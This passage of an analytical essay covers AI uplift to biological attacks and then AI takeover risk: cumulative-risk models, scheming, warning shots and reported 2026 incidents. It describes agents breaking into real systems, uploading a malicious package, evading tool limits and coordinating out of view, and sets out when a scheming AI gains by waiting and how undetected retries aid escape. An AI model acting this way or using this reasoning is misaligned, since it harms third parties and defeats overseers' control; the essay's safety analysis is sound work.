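Future AI might also help with the physical work more directly. Righetti suggests that a model could watch through a camera and correct a novice's technique as they work. The novice would then learn during an experiment, instead of weeks later, whether it was succeeding. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for manual skill, though their operators could check what customers asked for.

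Forecasters expect slower progress. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record of forecasting. Before respondents saw the trial's results, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Afterwards, it was 7% for a repeat with 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030. The virologists had overestimated the most, with a median forecast of 40%. The new forecasts might be too low, since AI's scores on knowledge tests have tended to improve faster than forecasters expect.

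Experts may also be more important to study than novices. They already have the practical skill and are better at spotting a wrong answer, so good advice could remove the last obstacle. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully viable. That test covered only planning, and Hong and colleagues' trial did not include experts, so neither study shows how much AI helps experts in the lab.

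Some sceptics object that the focus on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes this warning from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher. States can pay for years of physical attempts and hire skilled staff, so they depend less on AI to make retries affordable. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and for tests that resemble real conditions.

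### Many groups instead of many attempts

Even if each group can make only a few attempts, the total may be large if many groups try. If a thousand groups each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The number of groups therefore matters as much as each group's chance of success, and is even harder to measure.

Righetti, who also co-authored the laboratory trial, estimates the risk from lone attackers. The model multiplies the number of people with enough money and education by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could overcome practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release causes an epidemic. The estimated risk is 0.15% a year without advanced AI help. It would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of moderate difficulty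 and also helped attackers plan. The increase corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

If the annual risk stayed constant and years were independent, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would rise from 1.5% to about 10%. Righetti's scenario is much more pessimistic than the trial, in which the AI group was no more likely to complete the core tasks. The estimate for the AI scenario is also very uncertain, ranging from 0.15% to 13% a year. Eleven outside reviewers gave a somewhat lower median of 0.6%.

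A would-be attacker's patience also limits retries. Righetti estimates that the number of people still trying halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about a third would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. In the forecasts Righetti uses, people who kept going for at least a year would account for 63% of the successes among science graduates without AI. Most potential attackers would give up sooner, so AI that shortened the work to a few months could reach many more of them than AI that helped only the most persistent.

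The number of steps also affects who is most dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 skilled groups that get each step right 80% of the time, and a million unskilled groups that do so 20% of the time. If a project has ten steps, about 107 skilled groups would succeed and probably no unskilled ones. With five steps, about 320 of each would succeed, and with three, 8,000 unskilled groups would succeed and 512 skilled ones. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* finds the same pattern in a more general model. If AI makes whole steps unnecessary, the main threat could therefore shift from a few capable groups to many weaker ones.

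Estimates of how many people would try differ because so few ever have tried. Righetti assumes that each year about 0.3 in a million capable biologists with PhDs would try, and that the rate among capable science graduates is a tenth of that. The overall risk is roughly proportional to these rates, so someone who thinks potential attackers are a tenth as common would estimate the risk in the AI scenario at about 0.1% a year.

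Few people have tried to cause an epidemic, perhaps because almost nobody wants to, or perhaps because those who do have considered it too difficult. Better AI would change little in the first case, but in the second it could lead more people to try as well as help those who would have tried anyway. Righetti partly accounts for these new attackers by assuming that people without PhDs try twice as often in the AI scenario.

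Experts' warnings have not been reliable either. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, prominent figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist has caused mass casualties with a biological weapon since. That counts against the boldest predictions, but 30 years without an attack are compatible with an annual risk of up to 9.5%, so we cannot use this record to distinguish Righetti's 0.15% from 1.0%.

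The groups' chances may also rise and fall together. If they all rely on the same few AI models, a wrong answer could hold them all back, and a better model could help them all. A long period without incident while models were weaker would then be weak evidence about the risk after such a release.

### Screening, policing and public health

Many companies that synthesize DNA screen their customers' orders. Righetti wrote in 2025 that government screening guidelines were not legally binding and that companies varied in how well they followed them. If a company refuses an order and does nothing else, the attacker loses little. But if companies report suspicious orders and share what they learn, a refused order can lead the police to the attacker and end the project.

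The police have more time to notice a biological project than a computer attack, but they don't always use it. Studies that Righetti cites found that 26% of lone terrorists revealed specific plans and 76% leaked some information. But another study found that an average of 1,900 days passed between lone terrorists' first preparations and their arrest. Officials discovered an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, because of a building code violation.

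If stricter screening and better policing each halved the remaining risk, Righetti's figure of 1.0% a year would fall to 0.25%, and the ten-year chance would fall from about 10% to 2.5%. This assumes that the two measures fail independently, but Righetti points out that someone capable enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably also better than average at overcoming the other obstacles.

Public-health measures act after a release, so they can help even if every earlier layer has failed. Righetti gives a released virus about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Detecting an outbreak sooner, isolating cases and developing vaccines quickly could lower both that chance and the number of deaths, however many attempts the attacker had made. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, so their value does not depend on estimates of how many people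 would attempt an attack.

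## Does the argument apply to an AI takeover?

If an AI system tried to take over, it would be the attacker, and failure could have far worse consequences for it than an ignored phishing email has for a fraudster. Nobody has seen such an attempt, so nobody can measure how often one would succeed. Takeover attempts are also harder to count than hacking attempts.

### What counts as an attempt

A takeover attempt is one complete try, by one AI system or several acting together, to gain power that people can't take back. It succeeds if people permanently lose the ability to correct the systems or shut them down, and fails if they keep it. If an AI copied its own weights to an outside server, that would be only one step, and the attempt would have neither succeeded nor failed while the copy kept running there.

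A thousand copies working on the same plan make a single attempt. The number of attempts, N, becomes large only when we count those by different models, from different developers, over many years. These models might have incompatible goals, so a failure that ends one model's chances may do little to reduce the next one's, depending on what people learn from it.

By this definition, none of the known break-ins by AI agents in 2026 was an attempt at takeover. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did coordinate, but they were trying to pass a test.

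### How small yearly risks add up

One reason to apply the argument to a takeover is that people could not undo one. A single success would be enough, so the fifth condition clearly holds. An AI with thousands of copies could also try many ways past an obstacle at once. Each new model and each developer brings another chance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

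Suppose each of four developers builds a model with a 5% chance of taking over. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19% if the outcomes are independent, but only 5% if the models would all succeed or all fail. The real chance would probably be in between, because developers use similar methods but differ in how careful they are.

Risk also accumulates over time. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% this year (a number chosen only for illustration).

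| What happens to the yearly risk | Risk in the tenth year | Chance of a takeover within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 1% | 10% |
| It halves every year, because failed attempts lead to reforms | 0.002% | 2% |
| It grows by a quarter every year, as AI becomes more capable | 7% | 29% |
| It grows by half every year | 38% | 73% |

The direction of the trend therefore matters much more than the exact risk in the first year. Reforms could lower the risk while growing capability raises it. If better AI raises the risk by 50% every year, reforms would have to halve it about every 20 months to keep it level.

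The 1% might also reflect uncertainty about what AI is like. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the ten-year risk is 6.5%, because more years add no risk if takeover is impossible.

### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a bleaker argument in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), where people are the ones who can't retry. The argument concerns alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The "first critical try" comes when people first run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if its alignment has failed, in which case they don't get to try again.

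Scientists normally get as many tries as they need. Yudkowsky's example is the sigmoid, a mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers discovered and popularised a simpler one that worked better. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The danger is that the simple solutions that work may be found only after they are needed.

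If the first misaligned AI able to take over is very likely to succeed, a single attempt (N = 1) is enough, so this argument doesn't rely on unreliable AI or on many attempts.

People will have had plenty of practice on weaker systems by then, but Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will apply to an AI that could take over. The argument also assumes that the jump to such an AI is large. If capability grows gradually, the first AI that could take over might have only a 5% chance of succeeding, so people would probably survive its attempt and learn from it.

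### A long chain and a shared shutdown

The argument might not apply to an AI takeover because one failed attempt could prevent any more. In the earlier detection formula, S = p/(p + d − pd), p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, d is the chance that a failed attempt leads to a response that stops the attacker, and S is the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. If people always notice a failed takeover and shut down every copy of the model, d = 100% and S = p. Cheap computing and extra copies then give the AI no extra attempts.

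A takeover would also require many steps, and the AI might be able to retry those. Suppose there are ten steps and each try at a step has a 50% chance of working. An AI that gets only one try at each step has a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. If it can keep trying until people notice a failed try and shut it down, its chance depends on how often they notice:

- If they notice half of the failed tries, the chance is 1.7%.
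- If they notice a tenth of them, it is 39%.

So a long chain offers good protection only if people notice failures at each step. In the worst of the four incidents Anthropic examined, nobody noticed them in time. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, a public software library, and upload a malicious package. The email account required a phone number, so the model looked for a way to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic discovered this later, when it searched its records.

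Some steps would be harder to retry unnoticed. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that any plan for world domination would include steps that even a very intelligent AI couldn't work out in advance. Building a new kind of weapon, for example, would probably require many physical experiments, which take time, can go wrong through bad luck and give people something to detect.

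A shutdown may also miss some copies. If a model's weights are already on other people's computers, its developer can switch off only the copies on its own machines.

### Early failures as warnings

titotal's "bullseye framework" pictures two targets. An AI hits one if its goals are safe enough that it doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone, and the other if it is capable of doing so. What matters is which target AI development hits first. An AI that wants to take over but can't would produce a "warning shot". People would then monitor AI more closely, which makes the next takeover harder, and put more effort into safety, which makes the next AI less likely to want one.

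In one of titotal's illustrations, only one AI in a million is friendly at first, but only one in a billion could take over. If a million hostile AIs tried independently, the chance that any succeeded would be about 0.1%. After some rebel and fail, reforms raise the share of friendly AIs to one in a thousand and later to half.

The obvious objection is that people will go on to build more capable AI. In the illustration, the one-in-a-billion chance never rises because titotal assumes that closer monitoring cancels out the growth in capability, and it drops to almost zero once safe AIs help with the monitoring. If capability grows faster than monitoring can offset, the warnings only delay a takeover. titotal answers that safe AI systems will improve too. If every rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful systems on people's side, making all of them more powerful doesn't help the rogue one.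 This answer holds only if most of the powerful systems are safe.

Others reach similar conclusions from the behaviour of current agents. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between AI agents' capability and their reliability protects people against a sudden takeover for now, but will eventually close. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the public learned about "rogue" agents while these were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

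### Have people acted on the warnings?

OpenAI and Anthropic responded quickly once the incidents of 2026 became public. Just over a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and announced three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

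The US Senate also responded, with a hearing on "Rogue AI" at which METR's president testified on 30 September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). These responses followed incidents that did fairly little damage, so a failed takeover would presumably provoke a much stronger one.

But several of the warnings took months to reach anyone who could act on them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI seems to have known about this long before the public did (Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). OpenAI's agents were already getting onto the internet in May, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky,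 Soares and Sabien (2026)), a post marking a year since the book of that name. OpenAI said little about it publicly until the end of July. Other developers, governments and researchers can't learn from a warning that a company doesn't share.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who are fairly optimistic about society's ability to adapt, concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

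It is also hard to tell how much safer the models have become. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded the package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If takeover risk fell by that much every year, it would fall slightly faster than in the second row of the table. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested.

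### When an AI would do better to wait

A model that behaves well only while it thinks people are testing it might not produce a warning shot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where he defined a schemer as a model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. This strategy makes sense only if the model cares about what happens after training, expects its goals to survive training, and thinks it will eventually have a good enough chance of escaping or taking over.

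Suppose an AI has a chance p of taking over now and a larger chance P later, and let r be the chance that it is still running with the same goals when the better opportunity comes. If takeover is all it cares about and it gets only one attempt, it should wait whenever

rP > p.

If a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success now and a 30% chance in two years, waiting is better as long as r is above about 3%. Developers replace and retrain their models often, so r could be low. titotal argues that some AIs would rebel early because they expect a more powerful AI with different goals to overtake them. These attempts would probably fail, but they would warn people about the AIs that were still waiting.

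An AI may also get something it values from cooperating. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to it, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation v, it should try only if its chance of success, p, is greater than v. If v is 0.05, an AI with a 1% chance of success should not try, even if it will never have a better opportunity.

A capable and careful AI would therefore probably wait for good odds and make one attempt, rather than make a hundred with a 1% chance each. It would use retries for the steps where failure goes unnoticed. The attempts people saw would come mostly from systems that misjudged their odds, didn't care about the consequences or were about to be replaced. Almost all of these attempts could fail while the danger from a patient system kept growing.

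It is hard to learn much from an absence of takeover attempts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal of taking over. If testing would expose such a goal half the time, a clean test lowers that estimate to about 5%. If testing would expose it only 1% of the time, the estimate falls only to 9.9%. Warning shots are therefore most likely to come from the AIs that pose the least danger, and their absence is weak evidence about the others.

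Current models don't look like patient schemers. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. A sensible schemer would have avoided an action that was so likely to attract attention and would bring so little power. But these incidents can't rule out a different model that behaves more carefully.

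### Rare behaviour or rare situations?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In different cases, Claude:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
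- got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool.

Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Such behaviour shows up partly because there are so many runs to search. When Anthropic looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found only the four incidents it already knew about, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

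That rate greatly understates how often the behaviour occurs in situations that bring it out, because most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. When AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The true rate in that setting could plausibly be between about 10% and 36%.

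A takeover attempt could follow the same pattern. If a model would seize power only when it had a real opportunity, hundreds of millions of ordinary runs might show nothing unusual. Once the opportunity came, many copies might act the same way. Running a model a huge number of times is a good way to find rare accidents in familiar situations, but it can't show what the model would do in a situation that none of the runs included.

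A single run can also be misleading when the situation does arise. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then identified them as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anyone who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

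### Low risk because of limited ability

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on the models' training and Anthropic's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

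METR's reassurance rests mostly on the first of the five conditions. If an AI has almost no chance of taking over, it doesn't matter much how many copies it has or how often it tries. But this reassurance holds only while the models remain too weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on limited capabilities, and AI has become much more capable since. On AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI's models went from always failing to always succeeding within about four months.

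The ability to do AI research is one of the abilities that could change the picture fastest, because it could shorten the time until a more dangerous model arrives. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in this area. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
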